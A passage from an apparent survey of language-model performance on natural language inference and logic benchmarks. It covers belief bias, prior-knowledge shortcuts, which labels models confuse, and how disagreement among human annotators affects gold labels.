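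Answering without the text can also take some skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the answer options from three sets of knowledge questions. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, the school science set. Letting the models reason at length significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 cases with the full question and in 15 of 36 with only the options.

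The researchers then read 180 chains of thought for ARC questions. In some, the model used shallow tricks, like picking the only option that wasn't a kitchen item. In others, it recalled facts, eliminated false options or inferred the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the original 83% of the time if the model's answer was right and 9% if the answer was wrong. A chain of thought may not reflect how the model chose its answer, though these chains passed three standard checks.

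This strategy should work less well on logic questions, since a question like "which of the following weakens the argument?" is easy to guess but doesn't help without the argument. The options can still be logically related, as in the ReClor question on reading lessons, where one wrong option implied the right one. Some of GPT-4's 52.1% could come from reasoning about these relations rather than about the passage.

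### Hypotheses that match prior knowledge

Prior knowledge raises a model's score when the right answer agrees with it. In NLI it can also lower the score, because a true statement need not follow from the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured this negative effect in GPT-3.5, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B.

Each model first labeled the hypothesis alone as true, false or unknown. It then judged whether a premise entailed the same hypothesis, after the premise's main verb phrase had been replaced at random. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A model that relied on the premise should almost never have answered entailment. GPT-3.5 did so for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had labeled true on their own and for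 18.8% of the others. For LLaMA and PaLM, too, the first rate was about twice the second. A hand check found that 9.6% of the random premises still entailed the hypothesis.

An instruction to "ignore the veracity of these statements" barely helped. GPT-3.5's rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%.

In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues kept the verbs and changed the names. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds after changing India to Helsinki and rice to apples. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rarely mentioned names, and 55.3% with common ones. The researchers conclude that names work as an index to what a model has memorized, and that familiar names in unfamiliar combinations interfere with its inferences.

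The team also split the items by whether the gold label agreed with the model's prior view. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when they agreed and 10.8 when they conflicted. The effect was smaller for PaLM on RTE-1, an older set with more varied sentences, where the score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

In a smaller test, GPT-4 had the same weakness. Its F1 score, which combines the share of entailments a model finds with the share of its entailment answers that are right, was 85.1 on the agreeing items and 67.6 on the conflicting ones. Answering "entailment" every time would have scored 70.3 and 62.0. The split used a majority vote of the other three models on which hypotheses were true, so it only approximates GPT-4's own prior view.

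Besides memory, the models used word frequency as a shortcut. Specific verbs tend to be rarer than general ones, so a premise with a rare verb often entails a hypothesis with a common one, as when "sprint" entails "run". With random premises and placeholders for the names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer entailment when the verbs fitted that pattern. McKenna and colleagues note that some accuracy remains after they control for both shortcuts, and that it may come from real inference.

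In these errors, the model labels neutral items as entailments, which is the opposite of missing a proof. They could have lowered GPT-4's NLI scores in 2023 on datasets whose neutral hypotheses sounded true.

### The same argument with different content

Another way to separate logic from knowledge is to keep an argument's form and change its content. The step from "All birds fly" to "Penguins fly", which is labeled incorrectly in LogiEval's instructions, is valid, but its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but its conclusion is true. People tend to reject the first argument and accept the second, an error that psychologists call belief bias.

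Language models show the same bias, but its size depends heavily on the model. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares 14 models on syllogisms where validity and plausibility agree and syllogisms where they conflict. Twelve did better on the first kind, and the average gap was 10.81 points. The gap was under two points for the best models and reached 46.9 for the weakest.

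Multiple-choice answers don't remove the bias toward plausible conclusions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues in which models had to choose a syllogism's conclusion from a list. The models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

A small content effect isn't evidence of skill on its own, because a model that guesses at random has none either. SemEval, a yearly contest for language-processing systems, accounted for this in 2026 by combining accuracy and content effect in one score. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organizers used 960 syllogisms, balanced by validity and believability, and scored each system as accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)), where CE is the size of the content effect. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy,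 while a CE of 1 divides it by 1.69.

The closest test on three-label NLI uses 81 FOLIO problems in which Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced key nouns with implausible ones, leaving the logic and gold labels unchanged. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann ran five open models on the original and altered problems in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), once answering directly and once with a chain of thought.

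| Model | Direct answer, original nouns | Direct answer, swapped nouns | Chain of thought, original nouns | Chain of thought, swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.19% | 44.44% | 87.65% | 61.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.42% | 48.15% | 92.59% | 72.84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.95% | 65.43% | 87.65% | 86.42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.12% | 72.84% | 92.59% | 90.12% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.59% | 81.48% | 88.89% | 90.12% |

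All five models lost at least 11 points on the problems with swapped nouns when they answered directly. With a chain of thought, three of the five lost almost nothing, and the largest, Qwen2.5 32B, got one more problem right than with the original nouns. Most of GPT-4's answers in 2023 were direct, so prior knowledge probably distorted its scores more than it would distort a reasoning model's.

Odd nouns could also lower accuracy without any bias, by making the sentences harder to read. A result from Bansal and colleagues counts against this. When the models only translated the sentences into formal logic and a theorem prover decided the label, no model's accuracy fell by more than five points after the swap. The prover's decision doesn't depend on what the nouns mean, so the models evidently translated the strange sentences about as well as the ordinary ones.

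An instruction to ignore prior knowledge may work better with these later models than it did with GPT-3.5. *JustLogic* tells models to use only the paragraph, and its solved examples include conclusions whose real-world truth conflicts with the right answer. The researchers compared five models on arguments whose conclusions were factually true and arguments whose conclusions were false. Over the full range of proof lengths, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did relatively worse when the conclusion was false, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B did about equally well on both, and o1-mini did better when it was false.

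## Which of the three labels models get wrong

Most of the errors models make on NLI involve the neutral label, and they rarely mistake an entailment for a contradiction. A model either draws a conclusion the premise doesn't support when the correct label is neutral, or answers neutral because it stops before finding the proof. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these errors, so researchers also count a model's answers for each label.

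### Reading a confusion matrix

*FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) took its premises from annual reports, regulatory filings and earnings calls. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the hypotheses. Three annotators with a background in finance labelled each pair, and the majority decided the gold label. Llama 3.1 70B did best of the models tested. The table counts its answers on the 2,057 pairs whose hypotheses GPT-4 wrote.

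| Gold label | Answered entailment | Answered contradiction | Answered neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 880 | 13 | 60 | 953 |
| contradiction | 20 | 539 | 55 | 614 |
| neutral | 209 | 45 | 236 | 490 |
| Total | 1,109 | 597 | 351 | 2,057 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. Each row holds the items with one gold label, and each column holds the items the model gave one answer. The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 1,655, for an accuracy of 80%.

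The model labelled 92% of the entailments and 88% of the contradictions correctly, but only 236 of the 490 neutral pairs (48%). It labelled 209 neutral pairs (43%) as entailment, but only 60 of the 953 entailments (6%) as neutral. Its "entailment" answers were right 79% of the time, and nearly all the wrong ones were for neutral pairs.

The model was right on 98% of the 1,452 pairs where neither the gold label nor its answer was neutral. It could tell what the premise supports from what it contradicts, and failed mainly at recognizing when the premise does neither. The results were similar on the 1,247 pairs whose hypotheses Llama itself wrote, where it labelled 195 of 505 neutral pairs as entailment.

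In one of these errors, the premise is that a partner company will keep to its franchise agreements and "be economically prudent". The hypothesis is that the company will prioritize cost-effective decisions to ensure its long-term financial sustainability. The gold label is neutral because a prudent company need not put cost first, even though the hypothesis sounds like a paraphrase of the premise.

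Magomere and colleagues read 60 of the model's errors. In 26% of them, the model had assumed something the premise did not contain. Another 44% were on ambiguous items, such as sentences from earnings calls with a "we" or "that" whose meaning depended on the rest of the call.

The way the team built the dataset probably makes this kind of error more common than in ordinary text. The annotators accepted only 54% of the hypotheses that GPT-4 had written as entailments. They relabelled many of the others as neutral because GPT-4 had added details that the premise lacked. The neutral items therefore include many that are close to entailments and that one language model had already mislabelled.

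The standard for entailment is also looser in places than the written definition, which requires the premise to guarantee the hypothesis. In the paper's opening example, the premise describes a company with stable cash flow, a shrinking market share and rising costs. The hypothesis that the company is "likely facing increasing financial pressure" counts as entailment because a financial analyst would infer it. A model has to distinguish this inference from the one about prudence, which is not allowed, without a rule that explains the difference.

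### Contracts and mathematics

Newer models make the same error on contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 items from ContractNLI, a dataset of real non-disclosure agreements, by strict logic. This changed 71 entailments and 18 contradictions to neutral. In one item, the premise says that the recipient may use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the hypothesis says that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The label is neutral because the premise does not say that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

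The team added variants of some items, bringing the total to 610, and tested five models. The prompt contained the annotators' own guidelines, which forbid relying on legal knowledge or common business practice. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 68%. Every model's most common error was labeling a neutral item as entailment, which happened on 12% to 30% of all items. The reverse error happened on 1% to 10%.

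Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five models, mistook neutral items for entailment on 20.3% of all items and for contradiction on another 10.5%. Based on the published figures, 55% to 60% of all items were neutral, so it got more than half of the neutral items wrong.

The model's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 53.2% when a more elaborate prompt asked it to find the relevant clauses, match up the terms and spell out the assumptions behind the contract. With this prompt, 43.9% of all items were neutral ones that the model labelled as entailment or contradiction. Asking it to spell out assumptions may well have encouraged it to rely on them.

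Some of the strict labels are debatable. One premise covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the hypothesis that this may include verbally conveyed information is labelled neutral. Most readers would say that speaking is a way of disclosing information, but a model that answers "entailment" is marked wrong. The two annotators also often disagreed over whether a label should be entailment or neutral.

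Most models still do worst on neutral pairs when the language is precise. *Math Natural Language Inference* tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 279 pairs that three researchers wrote based on sentences from abstracts in category theory, a branch of pure mathematics. The models scored between 71.0% and 91.0%. Eight of them labelled more than 90% of the contradictions correctly but did worst on neutral pairs. Accuracy on neutral pairs ranged from 48.4% for Llama 3 to 84.9% for Claude 3.

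On these pairs, the models often labelled neutral pairs as contradictions. GPT-4 labelled 20.4% of the neutral pairs as contradictions and 10.8% as entailment. In one pair, the premise says that "in the nilpotent case" an object is known to be a Kan complex, and the hypothesis says that the object is not known to be one. The hypothesis could be true of the general case, but the models ignored the condition and labelled the pair a contradiction.

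The errors went the other way on 89 pairs that GPT-4 wrote. When GPT-4 judged the 29 pairs it had written as neutral, it labelled 12 as entailment and none as contradiction. The direction of a model's errors therefore seems to depend on the wording of the hypothesis. Some of those 12 answers may have been right, since the mathematicians agreed with only 74 of GPT-4's 89 original labels.

### Stopping too soon on long arguments

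On *JustLogic*, models make the opposite error. A program builds each item by starting with its logical structure. It picks a conclusion and one of seven valid argument forms that would establish it, such as "if p then q; p; therefore q". It then adds arguments for some of the premises, and repeats this until the item contains between one and seven argument forms, a number called the proof size.

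Next, the program replaces the letters with random sentences from a database of about a million general statements. In one example, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that each of these would imply that fertilizers contain phosphorus. It follows that fertilizers contain phosphorus.

Last, the program writes the statement that the model has to judge. For True items it uses the conclusion, and for False items the conclusion's denial. For Uncertain items it uses a sentence from the database that is on the same topic but isn't part of the argument. The researchers checked all 7,000 items with truth tables, which agreed with the label on 6,972.

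The table shows the share of each label that six of the models got right on the test set, where 34.9% of items are Uncertain.

| Model | True | False | Uncertain | How often it answered Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6% | 69.3% | 95.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.9% | 40.1% | 96.2% | 56.3% |
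| Llama 3 8B | 58.1% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 67.7% |

GPT-4o-mini did worse than blind guessing on True items and answered Uncertain on about two-thirds of the test. GPT-5.5 made far fewer errors, but they were of the same kind. It got about 100 True and False items wrong and, judging from the published shares, answered Uncertain on nearly all of them.

Sometimes a model stops because it interprets a premise too cautiously. One program-generated premise, "Some people mistakenly believe that most roses grow fairly rapidly", means that most roses do not. GPT-4o reasoned that the sentence only reports a belief and concluded that it lacked the information to continue.

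A more elaborate system also errs mostly by answering Unknown. *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (2026) describes an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 that tries to establish both a statement and its negation, then compares the two verdicts. Across five logic benchmarks, 64.4% of its errors were Unknown answers to True or False items, 24.5% were overconfident answers, and 11.2% were swaps of True and False. The design contributes to this pattern because the agent answers Unknown whenever its checks are inconclusive.

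### Uncertain items that are easy to spot

The high scores on Uncertain items are weak evidence that models can recognize when a paragraph leaves a statement's truth open. A True or False statement in *JustLogic* repeats or denies something in the paragraph, whereas an Uncertain statement usually appears nowhere in it. The longest run of words shared by the statement and the paragraph averages about 10 words for True and False items and 2.5 for Uncertain ones.

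An appendix to the paper reports how well a rule can predict the labels without doing any deduction. The rule answers Uncertain when the statement's content doesn't occur in the paragraph, and otherwise chooses between True and False by looking for negative phrasing. It scored 71.8% when it matched only the visible words, and 79.6% when it could use the program's record of which sentences went where. The second score is higher than those of seven of the ten models tested.

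The researchers then rescored every model on only the items that the rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and Llama 3 70B from 64.6% to 49.1%, which widened GPT-5.5's lead from 24 to 34 points. The weaker models' scores had therefore depended more on the shortcut. The 18 human participants rose from 73.0% to 77.8%, so they were probably not using it.

The shortcut can't explain the errors on True and False items, where models often answered Uncertain even though the repeated words are a cue against it. The tendency to stop too soon is therefore real. The near-perfect scores on Uncertain items, however, are weak evidence of how models handle a statement that is closely related to the premises but does not follow from them.

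Models recognize neutral pairs much more easily when the two statements are unrelated. *Math Natural Language Inference* replaced every premise with the same irrelevant sentence, "Right adjoints preserve limits", and gave the pairs to four of the models. They answered neutral 96% to 100% of the time. With the real premises, the same four had recognized only 57% to 72% of the neutral pairs.

### Opposite errors on FOLIO

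FOLIO's premises are in ordinary English, but its items can need several steps of deduction, so either error could appear. Bansal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on the 204 validation items and made confusion matrices of the results. The model chose Uncertain too rarely, both when it answered directly (59% accuracy) and when it used chain of thought (71%). They suggest that it relied on surface patterns and gave definite answers when the evidence was inconclusive.

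*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* also used 204 FOLIO validation items, but its much stronger models made the opposite error. Of the 135 True and False items, GPT-5.2 labeled 56 Unknown and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled 98, although the prompt allowed Unknown only when the premises left both True and False possible. Of the 69 Unknown items, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer to only 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.

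The two studies used different inputs and prompts as well as different models. Qwen2.5 7B read English sentences after seeing eight solved examples, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the dataset's logical formulas and had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers warn that the second setup does not measure the two models' best performance.

### Model size, proof length or style of text

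Model size doesn't predict whether a model will answer Uncertain too often or too rarely. On *JustLogic*, Llama 3 70B gave that answer much more often than Llama 3 8B, while GPT-4o gave it less often than GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far more capable than Qwen2.5 7B, yet on items written in ordinary sentences, both too often gave a definite answer when the premises didn't support one. GPT-5.5's scores do suggest that more capable models miss fewer proofs.

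Proof length probably explains part of the tendency to stop too soon. GPT-4o got 77.3% right on items with a proof size of one to three, and 57.3% on items with a proof size of six or seven. OpenAI's o1 answered Uncertain on 90% of the longest items, though there were only ten of them. It often wrote shorter answers for proof sizes of five to seven than for three and four, as if it had stopped searching. At proof sizes of six and seven, o1 got 40% right, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5. Items with a proof by contradiction were also about 10 points harder than items of the same proof size without one.

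Proof length can't explain why a model reads too much into a single sentence from an annual report. The best evidence on that error comes from studies that gave the same model the same items in two forms. Wang and colleagues had each model translate the contract items into logical formulas, then label them as if it were running a solver, a program that checks formulas mechanically. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all items.

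| Model | Plain prompt: neutral treated as settled | Plain prompt: settled treated as neutral | Formulas: neutral treated as settled | Formulas: settled treated as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.8% | 3.0% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 14.1% | 5.1% | 40.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 17.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 8.2% | 22.2% | 9.2% |

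With formulas, all five models mislabelled fewer neutral items as entailment or contradiction, but mislabelled more entailment and contradiction items as neutral. For DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, the second kind of error became much more common than the first. DeepSeek's figures should be read with caution, because its errors with formulas add up to about 45% of items while its reported accuracy implies 36%. When a real solver did the last step, wrongly answering neutral was the more common error for all five models.

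Bansal and colleagues saw the same reversal on FOLIO. Qwen2.5 7B chose Uncertain too rarely when it labelled the English sentences itself. When it only translated them and a theorem prover chose the label, the prover chose Uncertain too often. One reason is that a translation can use "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another, and the prover cannot infer from the names that a cute dog is a dog.

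This suggests why the style of the text matters. In ordinary prose, a model can use the meanings of words to fill in missing steps, some warranted (a cute dog is a dog) and some not (a prudent company puts cost first). Formulas lack those meanings, so a model makes fewer unwarranted inferences but also misses more warranted ones. The hexagon study supports this explanation only in part. Overconfident answers were especially common on its set of philosophical propositions, as the explanation predicts, but also on ProofWriter, whose sentences are simple and machine-made.

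The choice of test items exaggerates the difference between models' errors on prose and on formal arguments. FinNLI pairs single sentences with hypotheses that elaborate on them, so it has many neutral items that are easy to mistake for entailment and few items that require long proofs. JustLogic has long proofs, and its neutral hypotheses are mostly off the subject. A model that mistakes elaboration for entailment and also misses long proofs would therefore seem overconfident on FinNLI and overcautious on JustLogic.

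## Human disagreement about the labels

A count of a model's errors is only accurate if the gold labels are correct. In SNLI, MultiNLI and the datasets built from them, the gold label comes from a vote among a few annotators, so a model marked wrong may have given the answer that most people would give.

### How a vote becomes a gold label

SNLI's premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. MultiNLI used the same method with a wider range of texts, as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes. For the development and test items, which researchers use to score models, the makers collected five labels per pair and used the majority label.

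Ichida and Meneguzzi (2020) give two examples of these votes in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*. All five workers agreed that a soccer game with several male players entails that some men are playing a sport. Four of the five said that a race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road", and one said neutral. The neutral vote is reasonable, since the man may be somewhere else.

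Most benchmarks collect only three to five labels per item, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026). When opinion is divided, the majority of so few labels can be misleading. If 60% of all possible workers would call a pair entailment and 40% would call it neutral, a random panel of five would have a neutral majority about 32% of the time.

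### Asking more people

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 premise-hypothesis pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 people about each pair for *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", with the middle for hypotheses that fit the premise but need not be true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

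They then tested whether the disagreement was just noise. For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One assumed a single true answer with random scatter around it, and the other allowed several clusters of answers. If people disagreed only through carelessness, the extra clusters would not help predict the held-back ratings, and for most pairs they didn't. But 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and where the models differed, the one with clusters usually predicted better. In one of the divided pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

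In a smaller experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. They judged two related words alone, then in a sentence, then with a whole paragraph as the premise, and the variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) kept the three labels and collected 100 new annotations for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MultiNLI items. They called the dataset ChaosNLI. Workers first had to pass a test on easy items, and the team blocked anyone who later mislabeled too many items with known answers. The examples below are shortened.

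| Premise | Hypothesis | Original five votes | 100 new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. | She is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols. | Adrin was preparing to fire. | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |
| A person glides with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

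In the first two rows, the original panel was unrepresentative, and a model that gave the answer chosen by more than 90 out of 100 people would have been marked wrong. In the third row, people really do disagree about the label, and collecting more votes does not resolve the disagreement.

The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These rates apply only to contested items, because the team had selected pairs on which exactly three of the original five workers agreed. As a share of the full development sets, the majority changed on 3.8% of items in SNLI and 5.1% in MultiNLI. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) warns that anything measured on ChaosNLI likewise applies only to contested items.

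The language models of 2020 made most of their errors on items that people disagreed about. When Nie and colleagues grouped the items by how much the 100 workers agreed, model accuracy fell from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least.

### Newer models and the spread of human answers

Reasoning models do not do much better on the contested items. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI before and after they wrote out a chain of thought. After reasoning, the models agreed with the human majority on 61% to 69% of the MultiNLI items, but five of the seven had agreed more often before reasoning. All seven improved on the SNLI items, reaching 75% to 78%.

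The team also gave each model the chains of thought that the others had written. The top answer depended almost entirely on the chain, while the division of the remaining probability between the other labels depended mostly on the model. Even so, reasoning brought most models' probabilities somewhat nearer to the human split. Accuracy on MultiNLI may have dropped because careful reasoning led models away from the crowd's everyday reading, but the experiment can't distinguish that from plain mistakes.

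Training for reasoning may make models worse at anticipating disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with chat models built on the same base. On the most contested items, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the split among human annotators in only 18% of comparisons. The tasks were hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot answers, which are more subjective than NLI.

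*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports new labels for 225 SNLI items whose original gold label was neutral. Five people labelled each pair, explained their choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They were unanimous on 105 pairs and split four to one on 68. On 31 pairs (14%), the new majority chose entailment. Scored against the original labels, a model that also chose entailment on those pairs would have made the most common error in the previous section, labelling a neutral item as entailment. The researchers picked items partly by how the label changed when the source photograph replaced the caption, so the 14% may not hold for neutral items in general.

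People were still fairly confident when they disagreed. Their average confidence was 4.7 on pairs that split three to two, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs.

Two of the 13 small models that Riedler and colleagues tested matched the new majority label on 91.4% of the 221 pairs that had one, but a program that always answered neutral would match it on up to 86%. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to human disagreement, with a median correlation of 0.235.

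*Math Natural Language Inference* reports that experts can disagree even about mathematical text, and that the models it tested varied less in their labels than people did. It also cites a 2024 finding by Madaan and colleagues that, in ordinary-language NLI, answers marked incorrect are rarely wrong and mostly concern items that people dispute.

### Two kinds of neutral

Much of the disagreement concerns the neutral label. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato argued in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (June 2023) that it covers both true neutrals, where the annotator finds no strong reason for entailment or contradiction, and conflicting neutrals, where there are strong reasons for both.

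One SNLI pair comes close to a true neutral. The premise describes someone in a leather jacket performing on stage, and the hypothesis is that the singer is on *American Idol*. Nothing in the premise suggests that show or rules it out, and four of five workers chose neutral.

Their example of a conflicting neutral is a pair about two people embracing, where the label depends on which way they face. In an ordinary hug they face opposite directions, but if one hugs the other from behind they face the same way. No label received a majority from the original workers. SNLI marks such pairs with a dash, and researchers leave them out of training and scoring.

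The embrace pair is neutral under the possible-worlds definition because the premise is true in both situations, and a model that reasoned strictly would label it neutral. The annotators presumably split because each pictured one scene and judged the hypothesis against it.

The team knew of no dataset that recorded why annotators chose neutral, so they used the votes as a proxy, treating high agreement as a sign of a true neutral and low agreement as a sign of a conflicting one. Among SNLI and MultiNLI items, neutral was the most common label where fewer than 80% of annotators agreed and the least common where all of them agreed.

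They also trained five small models on four labels instead of three. A catch-all "disagreement" label gave the worst results. Splitting neutral into high and low agreement gave better results, but so did splitting entailment or contradiction, so this is stronger evidence against the catch-all label than for two kinds of neutral.

Pairs with identical votes can differ a lot in how likely people think the hypothesis is. A later project asked people to rate the likelihood of SNLI hypotheses from 0 to 1. The *American Idol* pair averaged 0.01, while a pair in which a boy in a paddling pool is said to be cooling off during the summer averaged 0.89. Both had four votes for neutral and one for contradiction. A model that uses "entailment" to mean "very likely" would get the second pair wrong but not the first.

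### Labelling by linguistic tests

Some dataset makers replace the vote with a procedure. For the negation set NaN-NLI, Truong and colleagues had two annotators put each hypothesis through three tests. The premise entails the hypothesis only if it passes all of them:

1. Denying the hypothesis while asserting the premise should be impossible.
2. Doubting the hypothesis while asserting the premise should sound unnatural.
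3. Adding the hypothesis after the premise, with "in fact", should sound redundant.

Take the earlier pair about promising, with the premise "She didn't promise to help him" and the hypothesis "She promised not to help him".

1. "She didn't promise to help him, but she didn't promise not to, either." This is perfectly possible, so the hypothesis fails.
2. "She didn't promise to help him, but I am not sure whether she promised not to." This sounds natural, so it fails again.
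3. "She didn't promise to help him. In fact, she promised not to." The second sentence adds something, so it fails the third test too.

One failure would have been enough for a neutral label. The hypothesis "She didn't promise him help" passes all three, since denying or doubting it contradicts the premise and adding it repeats the premise. (The paper has this pair failing all three tests, which must be a slip, because its label is entailment.)

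The tests also separate entailment from what a speaker merely suggests. "Some students managed to pass, but I am not sure whether any failed" sounds normal, so "some students did not pass" is neutral given "some students managed to pass".

The two annotators had a high chance-corrected agreement of 0.86 before they discussed their differences. They still had to judge what sounds natural, but their question was narrower than that of a crowd worker deciding what is "definitely true". The annotators were also the paper's main authors, so agreement among outsiders might be lower.

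### Are majority labels a standard of correctness?

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the usual practice of labeling by vote "entailment by democracy". They accept voting as a way to study how entailment works in everyday language, because it records which inferences people make, but it gives no grounds for calling an inference correct or incorrect.

Belief bias could make some gold labels wrong. If three of five workers accept the invalid argument about roses and water, its gold label becomes entailment, and a model that correctly rejects the argument is marked wrong.

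The reply is that many uses of NLI need everyday inference. Researchers designed the task in 2005 as a step towards applications such as information retrieval, and their working definition of entailment was what a typical reader would infer to be most likely true. Annie Zaenen and colleagues objected immediately, arguing that the definition should limit how much world knowledge counts and should separate entailment from implicature. Manning defended natural judgments, and the large datasets mostly followed his approach, according to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski.

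An example that Ichida and Meneguzzi take from the NLI researcher Bill MacCartney supports a looser standard than strict entailment. The premise is that costs grew more than expected at several airlines in a poll. The hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. The hypothesis does not strictly follow, because an airline's costs can rise without the airline reporting it. But a search tool would work poorly if it did not connect the two statements.

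The reply justifies testing everyday inference, but not using the majority vote as the label. If a fifth of pairs have a real second cluster of answers, there is no single everyday standard. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the whole spread of human answers instead. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) recommends detecting ambiguous pairs. Either approach would test everyday inference better than accuracy against one label, but would not answer the logicians' objection.

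### Exam questions

Exam questions avoid most of this disagreement because examiners write the answer key. In the slides for their ChaosNLI talk, Nie and colleagues contrast tests like the SAT and GRE, where educators design the questions and answers, with benchmarks supplied by crowd workers. In the paper, they add that it is reasonable to assume a single correct answer when the aim is to test well-defined knowledge.

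Examiners make mistakes too, as the ConTRoL item about television illustrates. But the multiple-choice format hides many disputes that NLI exposes. Suppose a question asked which of four statements about the woman with headphones is best supported, and "She is listening to music" was plainly better than the other three. Everyone would pick it, whether they thought the premise guaranteed the music or only suggested it. In NLI, the first group would answer entailment and the second neutral, and one of them would be wrong.

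### How much disputed labels can explain

On MNLI, GPT-4 got 64.08% of 9,815 items right in 2023, so it missed about 3,500. The 9,815 items appear to come from the same development set as the 1,599 contested ones in ChaosNLI. If so, even if GPT-4 had missed every contested item, more than half of its errors would have been on pairs where at least four of the five annotators agreed.

The real effect of annotator disagreement was probably much smaller. Nie and colleagues had a second panel of 100 people label 200 of the contested MultiNLI items. The panel's majority matched the original gold label on only 66% of them. At that rate, a model that answered exactly like the panel would be marked wrong on about 540 of the 1,599 items, which would lower its accuracy on the full set by 5.5 points.

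Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data suggest a higher figure, since their raters' majority label matched the original MultiNLI label on only 71% of pairs. But the researchers divided the slider into three equal bands, so a hypothesis that raters found fairly likely counted as entailment. The pairs also came from the training data, where most pairs have only one label.

Disputed labels matter more for fine-tuned models, which make fewer other errors. RoBERTa-base missed about 580 of the contested MultiNLI items in the ChaosNLI tests. Its 90.02% accuracy in the 2023 evaluation means about 980 errors on the full set. The two figures come from separate training runs, but they suggest that more than half of its errors fall on the contested sixth of the data.

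These estimates leave out pairs where the annotators agreed with one another but used a looser standard than the prompt's "logically false". GPT-4 could lose points on these pairs too, and nobody has counted them.

Crowd disagreement cannot have lowered GPT-4's score on ConTRoL, whose labels come from examiners. It hardly applies to synthetic logic sets such as RuleTaker, FLD and JustLogic, because their labels follow from how a program built each item. People can still argue about the wording, for example whether a premise about a mistaken belief implies that the belief is false. But when GPT-5.5 answers Uncertain on a JustLogic item that has a valid proof, the answer is wrong however annotators would vote.

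## Checks on the reasoning behind a label

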